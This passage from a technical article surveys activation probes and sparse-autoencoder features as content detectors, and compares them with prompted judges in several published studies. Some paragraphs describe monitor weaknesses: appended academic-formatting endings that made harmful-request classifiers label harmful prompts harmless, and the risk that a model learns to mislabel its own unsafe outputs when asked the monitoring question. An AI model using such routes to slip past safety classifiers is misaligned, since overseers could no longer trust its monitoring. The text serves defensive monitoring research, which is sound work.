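z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

This reduces the effect of isolated spikes, which matter more here than usual because one flag blocks the rest of the reply. The other change gives each position its own weight in the loss:

loss = Σₜ aₜ · CE(*y*, z̄ₜ), with aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

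CE is the cross-entropy loss at that position, and τ is a temperature, set to 1. Suppose that in the conversation with the leak, a shared token has a smoothed score of −3 and a token in the address has a score of +4. The shared token's weight is then e^−7 times the address token's, or about a thousandth of it. The probe can therefore classify the beginning as harmless with almost no increase in loss, as long as it scores the address highly.

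In a harmless conversation, the same weights heavily penalise false alarms. If 100 positions have smoothed scores of −3 and one has +4, that one position gets 92% of the weight. The loss is 3.7, compared with 0.09 if all positions counted equally. Weighting by the absolute value of the score wouldn't work, because in a harmful conversation it would penalise the probe for confidently scoring positions as harmless before the harm appears.

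The softmax rule in the table uses similar weights to combine scores into one result for the finished text. Anthropic's version uses its weights to combine losses during training, and the probe still gives a separate result for each token.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past a model's safeguards. Either change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it further. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones did worse. A loss based on the highest score so far did worse than the weighted loss. One problem is that only the highest-scoring position affects the weights at each step.

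In use, Anthropic's probe replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁, so the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. An earlier Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also used such an average, with α = 0.5. At that setting, a single +5 after a run of −1s would raise the average to +2, so α needs to be smaller to keep one stray token from triggering a flag.

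### How many examples a probe needs

A few dozen examples can be enough to adapt an existing probe. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on their 8,000 synthetic messages, then continued training them on texts from the datasets they would be tested on. As few as 32 of these texts, half of them high-stakes, clearly raised AUROC. With more, the probes outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had beaten the probes trained only on synthetic data. The researchers didn't give their fine-tuned classifiers the same extra examples, so those classifiers might have improved as much or more.

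The synthetic messages still helped when 256 real ones were available. Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards worked slightly better than mixing them. An operator can therefore launch with a probe trained on synthetic data, label a small sample of live traffic, and continue training the probe on that sample.

Training a probe from scratch takes more data. With few examples, Tillman and Mossing's ordinary probes did worse than asking GPT-4o, but they improved steadily and could overtake it with enough data. For harassment and violence, the amount needed was still modest, since the whole collection had only 2,610 passages. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training texts for their cyberattack probes. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of the conversations they had, because training on more brought no improvement.

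The choice of probe design also depends on how much training data is available. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the mean probe performed best on small training sets, while the attention and softmax probes needed more examples to reach their best results.

Long texts are harder to train on because their activations take up so much space. Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, so they trained most of their probes only on short texts and looked for combining rules that would still work on long ones.

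### Non-linear probes and random seeds

Many probes are not linear. Taking a maximum is nonlinear, and so is attention, because its weights depend on the activations. Kramár and colleagues also pass every activation through a small neural network, with two layers of 100 units, before applying attention or MultiMax. On Llama 3.1 8B, such a probe with ten attention heads would have roughly 420,000 learned weights, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe.

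They also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The final design takes the highest and lowest values of each learned feature across the text. It performed about as well as their attention probe with rolling means.

The choice between a linear probe and a larger one matters for claims about what a model represents. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is available as a weighted sum of the activations, whereas a larger probe may have computed some of the information itself. An operator who only needs a detector can ignore this difference, but not the extra variation that comes with a larger probe.

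Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights has a single best solution, so repeated training gives the same probe if the optimiser runs for long enough. A non-linear probe starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called a seed, and different seeds can produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. They also used the validation data to set the threshold.

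Selecting the seed this way lowered test error by an average of 0.008 across designs, compared with using the median seed. The median gain was only 0.003, and for one design the selected seed did worse than the median seed. The choice of design mattered much more, since the best design had an error of about 0.025 and the linear mean probe had an error of 0.064.

The validation data often failed to identify the best seed. For one unstable design, the median seed of the hundred had a test error of 0.076, the seed selected on validation data had 0.045, and the best seed had 0.022. Selecting the seed by its test error would have understated the error by about half. When a paper compares non-linear probes, it is therefore worth checking how many seeds the researchers trained and which data they used to choose among them.

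## Using sparse-autoencoder features in the detector

Training a sparse-autoencoder (SAE) probe takes one more step than training an ordinary probe. After saving the activations, the operator converts them into SAE features, then fits the classifier to those features instead of the raw activations.

### From activations to features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give the formula for a common design called TopK. With the constants gathered together, the encoder computes

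*z* = TopK(ReLU(*W*(*x* − *c*) + *b*))

in four steps:

1. Subtract a fixed vector *c*, the average activation plus a learned correction, from the activation *x*.
2. Multiply the result by the matrix *W*, which has one row per feature, and add a constant for each feature. Every feature now has a score.
3. Set all negative scores to zero. This is the ReLU function.
4. Keep the *k* largest scores and set the rest to zero.

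In an example from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a sparse autoencoder converts 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which 8 are above zero.

For each feature, the decoder has a direction, a vector with the same number of entries as the activation. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder on millions of activations to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors. Since only a few features can be active at once, the SAE rebuilds activations most accurately when each direction matches something that recurs across many texts, such as surnames.

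Converting an activation into SAE features can lose information. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE has four features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). If the encoder uses the same vectors and all constants are zero, the feature scores are 3, 1, 2.6 and −3. With *k* = 1, only the first feature stays active and the decoder rebuilds (3, 0), so a probe on the features can't use the activation's second number.

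Another design, JumpReLU, replaces step 4 with a separate learned threshold for each feature. A detector that needs 20 JumpReLU features can compute only those 20 scores, whereas TopK has to compute every feature's score to find the largest. Computing all the scores for an SAE with 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B takes about 134 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe.

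### One feature or a thousand

The simplest SAE detector is a threshold on a single feature that already responds to the property. It needs labelled examples only to find the feature and set the threshold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found one feature in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99.

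Few properties match a single feature that well. "Personal data" covers names, addresses and numbers, so a detector for it would probably need several features. The usual recipe for choosing them is:

1. Compute the features at every token of each training text.
2. For each text, record the highest value that each feature reaches on any token.
3. Average these values over the positives and over the negatives, and rank the features by the absolute difference between the two averages.
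4. Keep the top features, for example 1,024 of them, and fit a logistic regression to their values.

The ranking uses the absolute difference because a feature that is more active in the negatives is also informative. In step 4, the penalty is usually on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) kept 1,024 features because earlier tests had shown little improvement beyond about 512. They tried four pooling rules, including the maximum over tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues kept 16 features for probes that were easy to interpret and 128 for better performance.

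Ranking features by difference in means can favor those with larger values, even when they separate the groups poorly. Suppose one feature averages 40 on positives and 36 on negatives but varies widely within both groups. Another is 1.5 on every positive and 0 on every negative. The first has the larger difference, although the second separates the groups perfectly. Dividing each difference by the feature's average value corrects for this. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, earlier work found that such a correction helps when the probe keeps fewer than 32 features and is unnecessary for larger sets.

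Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more features active per token gave better probes, while the total number of features made little difference. Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise got worse results from an SAE with 262,000 features, 259 of them active on average, than from one with 16,384 features and 408 active.

### Why the maximum suits features

Taking the maximum of each number separately across tokens works for features but can destroy the information in raw activations. Suppose a model represents a property as the first of two numbers minus the second, and a text has two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (0, 4). The difference is +2 for the first token, which has the property, and −4 for the second, which doesn't. Taking the maximum of each number gives (3, 4), a vector that belongs to neither token and has a difference of −1, so it no longer shows that the property was present.

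A feature that computes the same difference has the value 2 on the first token and zero on the second, where the encoder turns −4 into zero. The maximum is therefore 2, and the property can still be detected. Because features are never negative and are zero on most tokens, a feature's maximum shows whether something appeared anywhere in the text, and the other tokens can't cancel it. The individual numbers in a raw activation have no such meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that pooling raw activations this way works poorly.

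A raw probe can avoid the problem by scoring each token and taking the maximum score, which would give +2 in the example. Stray high scores in long texts remain a risk. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared this rule with using only the last token, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The maximum did worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC.

The mean sometimes works better than the maximum for features too. *AbsTopK* (2025) found it slightly better across 35 tasks such as identifying a text's topic or language, where the evidence is usually spread over the whole text.

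### The case for features

The SAE learns its features from unlabelled text, so the labelled examples are needed only to identify which ones matter. A classifier with 16 inputs is also far less able to fit coincidences than one with 4,096. Both points suggest that SAE probes should do well when labels are few or partly wrong. An operator can also look at which features the classifier uses and check whether they make sense.

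Anthropic reported early evidence in favour of features in October 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise harmful requests related to bioweapons. With maximum pooling, features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic test sets, or slightly better. Their advantage was clearest on a test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for features and 0.90 for raw activations.

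With Claude 3 Sonnet, however, raw activations slightly outperformed SAE features on a test set labelled "human". Bricken and colleagues suggest that maximum pooling may have made the classifier overfit to the synthetic training data, because it produced about 100 times as many active features per prompt. They also got better results after training the SAE on extra biology text, which an operator using a ready-made SAE can't do. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

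Goodfire's work for Rakuten and Tillman and Mossing's experiments also favoured SAE probes over probes on raw activations.

### Tests against stronger probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other methods. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from judging grammar to guessing whether a headline had run on the front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, picked the one with the best validation AUROC, and evaluated it on test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again.

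With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered average test AUROC. The researchers had expected features to help more in difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made positives as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these tests. They also tended to do worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being translated.

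This reversed an earlier, more favourable assessment. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led the paper, had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. They write in a post about the paper that they repeatedly saw promising results for SAEs, which disappeared when they built stronger baselines.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to commercial use, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards). Their second test set drew on other sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. It also included hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

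An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this second set. No single feature could fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 features fit it and were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the second set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations that the SAE had rebuilt. On prompts like the training data, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on the second set they scored 0.048 lower. The SAE therefore discarded information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. That may not be the whole explanation, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, and an SAE can represent misleading shortcuts as neatly as relevant concepts. If it does, using fewer features wouldn't make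 a probe less likely to rely on the shortcuts.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same gap in artificial activations, where the correct answers are known exactly, so wrong or ambiguous labels could not have distorted the comparison. The best SAE detected the features built into the data with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes on the activations.

Single features also generalise unevenly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that showed whether a question was answerable. The best features found in a search on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, were about 80% accurate on similar questions, while linear probes were about 90% accurate. Results varied greatly on four other datasets. A few features matched the linear probe on one set of reading questions, and several did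 well on equations, but they did poorly on yes-or-no questions. The linear probe did poorly on questions about celebrities.

Features that worked on the other datasets existed at one of the tested layers, but the search on SQuAD didn't find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Similarly, if an operator picks the feature that performs best on synthetic messages, it may not work on real traffic.

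When positive examples are scarce, adding many negative ones can improve a probe without an SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on 1 to 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045. The gain was only 0.012 on spam text messages, which differed from the training data.

### Why the results conflict

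Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines used for comparison with SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the Anthropic researchers took the maximum of each raw dimension, which puts raw activations at a disadvantage. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when both sides used only the last token. Using maximum pooling for the features, with raw probes still limited to the last token, raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks. Adding attention probes on raw activations, which can also use every token, lowered it to 8.7%.

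Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and warned against attributing conflicting results to pooling alone. Studies on both sides had experimented with pooling. The favourable results discussed in the review came from comparisons with last-token probes, but the studies also differed in their data, feature selection and classifiers. For instance, some converted each feature to an on-or-off value, though Kantamneni and colleagues tried this and saw no significant benefit.

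To settle the matter, an experiment would need to keep the model, layer, data and tuning effort the same and change one of these choices at a time. The SAE's training text should probably be varied too, since extra biology text helped in the Anthropic experiment and chat data helped in the Google DeepMind one. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the property is known in advance.

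### A fault in SAE training

Delisle and Tan describe a fault that could make SAEs look better than they are. In many language models, a few tokens have activations with enormous values in a few dimensions. Because of these massive activations, 70% to 99.9% of the variation can lie along a single direction. An SAE trained to minimise squared error will mainly learn to reproduce that direction, even if it has little to do with the content of the text.

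Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced 99.96% of the variance. But the dominant direction accounted for about 99.89% of the variance, and the SAEs missed 33% of the rest. The features also depended on the random start of training. When the researchers retrained the GPT-2 SAE from a different start, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model had no counterpart in the new SAE.

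The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the decoder's output. This made the most important features far more reproducible but hardly changed average probe accuracy. When Delisle and Tan fitted classifiers to 20 features on four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, with changes on individual tasks ranging from −2.4 to +3.1 points.

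The fault is also unlikely to explain the negative results above. Gemma 2 models were least affected by it, and the public SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma and Llama reproduced the rest of the variance almost as well as they reproduced the total. The fault matters more to an operator who trains a new SAE, or who picks a single feature because removing it has a large effect on the model.

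### Finding shortcuts in the training data

Inspecting SAE features has proved more useful than classifying with them. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training their final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent performance.

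Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting instructions that pushed their feature-based classifier towards "harmless". They wrote three endings that activated it, such as a request for 2,000 words with research quotes, and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier then labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, and the endings also worked against the classifier built on raw activations. Features can make a shortcut visible, but they don't stop a probe from relying on one, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) also found for detectors of malicious prompts.

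Raw probes can also reveal shortcuts, but this takes more work. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of human and AI-written texts in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. One sparse-autoencoder feature, active mainly on punctuation, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers ran a raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, its highest scores were on punctuation, which exposed the same shortcut. However, a raw probe gives only one combined score, so this method might miss the second or third most important shortcut.

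An operator can use an SAE to find faults in the training data even if the detector doesn't include one. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model being probed, because the faults are in the data. For example, an operator could examine its training messages with a public SAE for Gemma, fix the faults it finds, and train an ordinary probe on another model.

### What a feature's label proves

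Features have no names after training, so a language model usually reads passages in which a feature was highly active and writes a short description as its label. The label is a guess based on selected examples and can be wrong. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an operator searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

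The opposite mistake is to trust a feature because it performs well. Another feature separated headlines from the Obama administration from other headlines with an AUROC of 0.78, but its label described strings of numbers and mathematical notation. If the label is correct, the feature's performance probably came from a coincidental pattern in the dataset.

Even a correct label can suggest a broader concept than the feature detects. For example, the AUROC of the "living room" feature fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature was inactive on the French phrase, so it had detected an English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

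A feature can also be inactive when the property it is labelled with is present. SAEs sometimes learn a specialised feature that activates in place of a more general one on some inputs, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature labelled "surnames" might be active on "Keller" but not on "Okafor", because a narrower feature for Nigerian names activates instead. A detector using only the "surnames" feature would then systematically miss customers with Nigerian surnames, while a probe on many features could learn to use both.

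Researchers can test a feature's label by having a second model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. Delisle and Tan did this for the 100 most important features of an SAE on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. In one pairing of models, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.551, barely above guessing. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE raised it to 0.732. High scores aren't conclusive, though. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which SAEs for randomly initialised language models got average interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models in several settings.

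Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it fits only selected examples. Correct predictions on new positives and negatives are stronger evidence, and the best evidence comes from hard negatives and from showing that the label doesn't fit similar features equally well. To test the label "phone numbers", the shop would need messages with phone numbers in several formats, including some spelled out in words, and messages with order numbers, dates and prices as hard negatives. It would then measure recall and false positives as for any other detector.

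## Asking and probing the same model

When a probe on one model outperforms a judge built from another, the probed model may be the better one. Using the same model for both rules out this explanation, so the comparison is between asking the model a question and training a classifier on its activations.

### Four ways to read one model

An operator with full access to a model could get a verdict on Maria Keller's message in four ways:

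1. Ask whether the message contains personal data and take the model's written answer.
2. Ask the same question and compute the answer margin.
3. Ask the same question and apply a prompted probe to the activations at the end of the prompt.
4. Let the model read the message with no question and apply an ordinary probe.

The first three are closely related. The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's activation, and a forced choice between "Yes" and "No" depends only on whether the margin is above zero. Each step from activation to margin to answer can lose information about the message but can't add any, so, as Villuri and colleagues point out, the best achievable detection can't improve from one step to the next. A prompted probe on the last layer could have the same weights as the margin, so with enough suitable training data it should rank texts at least as well as the margin, though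 with few examples it may do worse.

This argument doesn't apply to an ordinary probe, because without the question the model may never work out whether the text has the property, or the evidence may stay scattered over many tokens. It also doesn't apply to a judge that reasons before answering, because writing out the reasoning adds computation.

### A model that always answered "Yes"

In their logic experiment, Villuri and colleagues compared the written answer, the margin and a prompted probe. They used 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out in 20 subject areas. They gave the model the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the conclusion followed. Each false conclusion differed from the true one by a single change in meaning, usually a negation.

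Qwen3-0.6B answered "Yes" every time, even when the prompt listed the two options in the opposite order. Its margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative. The researchers trained a probe on 29 of the 30 argument patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

They ran the same comparison on two larger Qwen3 models. In the forced choice, a program picks whichever of the two answers has the higher logit, so the model can't reply with anything else.

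| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with a fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Prompted probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

For the smallest model, moving the threshold added 31 points of accuracy, and the probe added about 9 more. The probe's lead over the margin in AUROC shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B. The 95% interval at 8B was from barely above zero to 0.019, so the lead is probably real but small. It can still matter on difficult cases, as the probe was right on 63% of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong.

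The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "Yes" nor "No" and were counted as errors. Accuracy on the other replies was 93.7%.

### Repairing the threshold

An operator can use labelled texts to set a judge's threshold, as with a probe. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best threshold was a margin of about 2.93, and it hardly changed when Villuri and colleagues left any one argument pattern out of the fitting.

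They got the same 81.0% without individual labels by setting the threshold at the median margin. This worked because they knew that half of the conclusions were valid. The same method would work on the ten shop messages from the first section, where half contain personal data and the median margin of 4.15 separates the two groups perfectly.

On live traffic with 1% positives, the equivalent threshold would be the 99th percentile of the margins. Choosing the threshold this way requires an accurate estimate of how common positives are. If the true share were 2%, flagging only 1% of messages could catch at most half of the positives.

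One shortcut is to measure the judge's bias on placeholder text with no real content and subtract it. In the logic experiment, this gave only 55.9% accuracy, and the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations between placeholders. The operator therefore needs real texts to set the threshold.

The threshold also needs refitting whenever the prompt changes. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, in 120 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy depended mainly on the average margin's distance from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The AUROC of the margins changed much less. A threshold fitted for one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on another phrasing with similar margins, but only 63% to 75% when the average margins differed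 by two standard deviations.

The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as answers, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking, but a few labelled examples would reveal it, and an operator could then switch to words such as "Yes" and "No".

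Probes can need similar corrections. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes probes that estimate whether a model's answer to a factual question will be correct. The probes' probabilities were far better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words. On a set of mathematics problems, the probes still tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, but their probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right.

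### Why an answer can be uninformative

Written answers can be at chance level for three reasons, which Villuri and colleagues distinguish by measuring the AUROC of both the margin and a probe.

| Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold is in the wrong place | Moving the threshold |
| Near 0.5 | High | The model computes a verdict that doesn't reach its output | Using the probe |
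| Low | Low | The probe can't find a verdict in the activations | Neither of these |

Qwen3-0.6B failed on the logic problems mostly because its threshold was in the wrong place. The probe's additional gain of 0.076 suggests that a small part of the model's verdict was also missing from its output.

The researchers gave the model a maze task to check that the test could also produce a negative result. Each prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and gave a possible final position. Qwen3-0.6B again answered "Yes" every time. With four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so neither did much better than guessing. With two or three moves, the margin's was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704, so the activations contained some information about the correct answer, much of which was missing from the output.

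A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a different kind of probe might find it. More often, other comparisons are hard to interpret because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model's threshold was misplaced or its internal verdict never reached the output. Either could explain the near-chance answers about code security described earlier and Goodfire's comparison of 96% with 51%.

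### What the text alone gives away

A probe could do well on the logic problems without any logic if the false conclusions simply sounded odd. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt, leaving only the candidate conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.962 with the correct premises, 0.828 with premises from a different problem, and still 0.817 with no premises. Much of the probe's success therefore came from the candidate conclusions themselves.

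How well the probe did without the premises varied with the type of false conclusion. For negations, it reached 0.933 without them. When the false conclusion kept the same words but swapped who did what, the probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That difference is good evidence that the activations reflect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In the maze task, the probe could not succeed by looking at the conclusion alone, because every false position was the correct endpoint of another path. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

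The problem was worse when models wrote their own conclusions and the researchers trained probes to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, probes on the activations had an AUROC of 0.818 under a strict definition of correctness, compared with 0.947 for a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness. Many wrong answers were fragments, recognisable from the text alone.

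Checking logic differs from detecting content because a model must work out from several sentences whether a conclusion follows, while a phone number appears in the text itself. If a text-only classifier succeeds in a study of hidden knowledge, that is a reason to doubt the study's result, but the same kind of classifier may be the cheapest detector available to an operator looking for phone numbers.

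The logic labels were also exact, whereas labels for harassment or personal data depend on how those terms are defined. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial English problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the probe's lead of 0.008 is a poor predictor of its lead in content detection. Comparing the margin with a probe, as they did, is still useful for that task.

### Harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment

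Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI compared the margin, prompted probes and ordinary probes on more natural texts. All their detectors used GPT-4o. They trained on up to 80% of each dataset and always tested on the same remaining texts.

| Property | Dataset | Positives in test set | Negatives in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2,610 passages labelled by experts | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | The same passages | 222 | 300 |
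| Correct answer to a factual question | 10,000 question-answer pairs | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Positive sentiment | About 10,000 film reviews | 871 | 835 |

The margin was a strong baseline, but prompted probes, ordinary probes and SAE probes could all outperform it with enough training data. Their lead was largest on wrong answers, where every kind of probe clearly beat the margin. All these results are AUROC scores, so a misplaced threshold can't explain them.

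One possible explanation is that the probes learned from the labels what OpenAI's experts meant by "harassment" or "violence". The prompt named the category without defining it, so the margin depended on GPT-4o's general idea of the word. If this is right, a more detailed definition in the prompt would have closed some of the gap. This explanation doesn't cover the result on wrong answers, where the labels came from an answer key.

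The wrong answers need a different kind of caution, because a probe could do well by recognising the kinds of questions GPT-4o can't answer, without checking any particular answer. The wrong answers came from GPT-4o itself, on questions chosen because it found them hard. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions for which all five were right or all five were wrong. They never put the same question in both the training and test sets, but similar questions could appear in both.

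Other findings make this explanation more plausible. Villuri and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would write a correct conclusion, and simple measures of the problem's difficulty predicted this better than any probe applied before the answer. The probes in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* failed to detect errors that a model made consistently. Probes may be good at detecting when a problem is too hard for a model but miss the mistakes the model makes with confidence.

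### What the question adds to a probe

In Tillman and Mossing's tests, prompted probes outperformed ordinary probes on the last token, especially when training data was scarce. With plenty of data, prompted probes did about as well as SAE probes. The researchers suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information into the last token.

A classifier trained on both a prompted probe's score and the answer margin did little better than the stronger of the two alone. This is unsurprising, since the model computes the margin from the same stream of activations that the probe uses.

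Asking the question doesn't remove the need for labels. The researchers adapted Linear Artificial Tomography, an earlier method that finds the main direction along which activations differ between passages. It uses the question but no labels. With few examples, it was sometimes competitive with the trained probes, but it didn't beat the margin, which needs no training.

Prompted probes also generalised well. For harassment and violence, the researchers trained on English and tested on other languages, and also tested a shift between single messages and multi-turn conversations. They compared detectors that did equally well on familiar texts. On unfamiliar texts, prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary last-token probes in all four combinations of category and shift, while SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in two. The differences were clearest across languages. The moderation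 test set had only 522 passages before the researchers divided it, so small differences are uncertain.

The judge was handicapped by its lightly tuned prompt and, as Tillman and Mossing acknowledge, by being unable to reason before answering. In the logic experiment, letting Qwen3-0.6B reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. A probe would have needed more training data to overtake a better judge.

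Another risk arises only when a model checks its own output. Tillman and Mossing warn that training could lead a model to label some of its unsafe outputs as safe, with the monitoring question as the trigger. This would affect prompted probes as well as judges. An ordinary probe can't trigger the behaviour this way because it adds no question. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of the problem in GPT-4o, but they didn't test a model with a strong incentive to mislabel its outputs.

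### Why worked examples helped in only one study

The two studies seem to conflict on whether worked examples help. In one, adding four examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the logic problems from 50% to about 82%. In the other, Tillman and Mossing added between 1 and 32 examples and saw no benefit. For harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse.

The difference in measures explains most of the disagreement. In Villuri and colleagues' measurements, adding examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, which is why accuracy rose so much. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Tillman and Mossing reported only AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, so they would have seen almost no gain even if the examples had the same effect on GPT-4o.

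This doesn't explain why extra examples made GPT-4o's ranking worse. Tillman and Mossing suggest that long prompts may have hurt performance, since the moderation passages were often hundreds of tokens long. An operator who can read the margin can get much of the benefit of worked examples by fitting a threshold, without lengthening every prompt.

### Hidden knowledge or more labels?

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a model's written answers with ordinary probes on a task closer to content detection. The task was to classify users' requests by three properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change such as a booking. They trained one probe per property on 1,600 requests and tested the probes on 920 others. To get the written answers, they gave the same model definitions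 of the properties and four worked examples.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three properties right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 68.0% for the model's written answers. For 29.6% of requests, the probes were right on all three properties and the written answers were not. The reverse was true for 3.6%. Across Llama and three other models of similar size, the gap between the probes and the written answers ranged from 25 to 38 points. Requiring all three answers to be right makes the gap larger than it is for any one property. For Llama, the gap was 18.5 points for outside information, 8.5 for calculation and 1.2 for requested changes.

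Choo and colleagues interpret the gap as information that the models encode but don't reliably use in their written answers. However, a simple classifier that counted short sequences of words and characters got all three properties right for 86.0% of requests. It was trained on the same 1,600 labelled examples as the probes and had no access to activations, yet it beat Llama's written answers by 18 points. Most of the 26-point gap could therefore come from the probes having more labels.

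The labels probably mattered because some definitions are conventions. For example, a request to find a hotel counts as asking for no change, even if the user obviously intends to book one. A probe can learn such rules from hundreds of labeled cases, while the judge has to apply them from a description.

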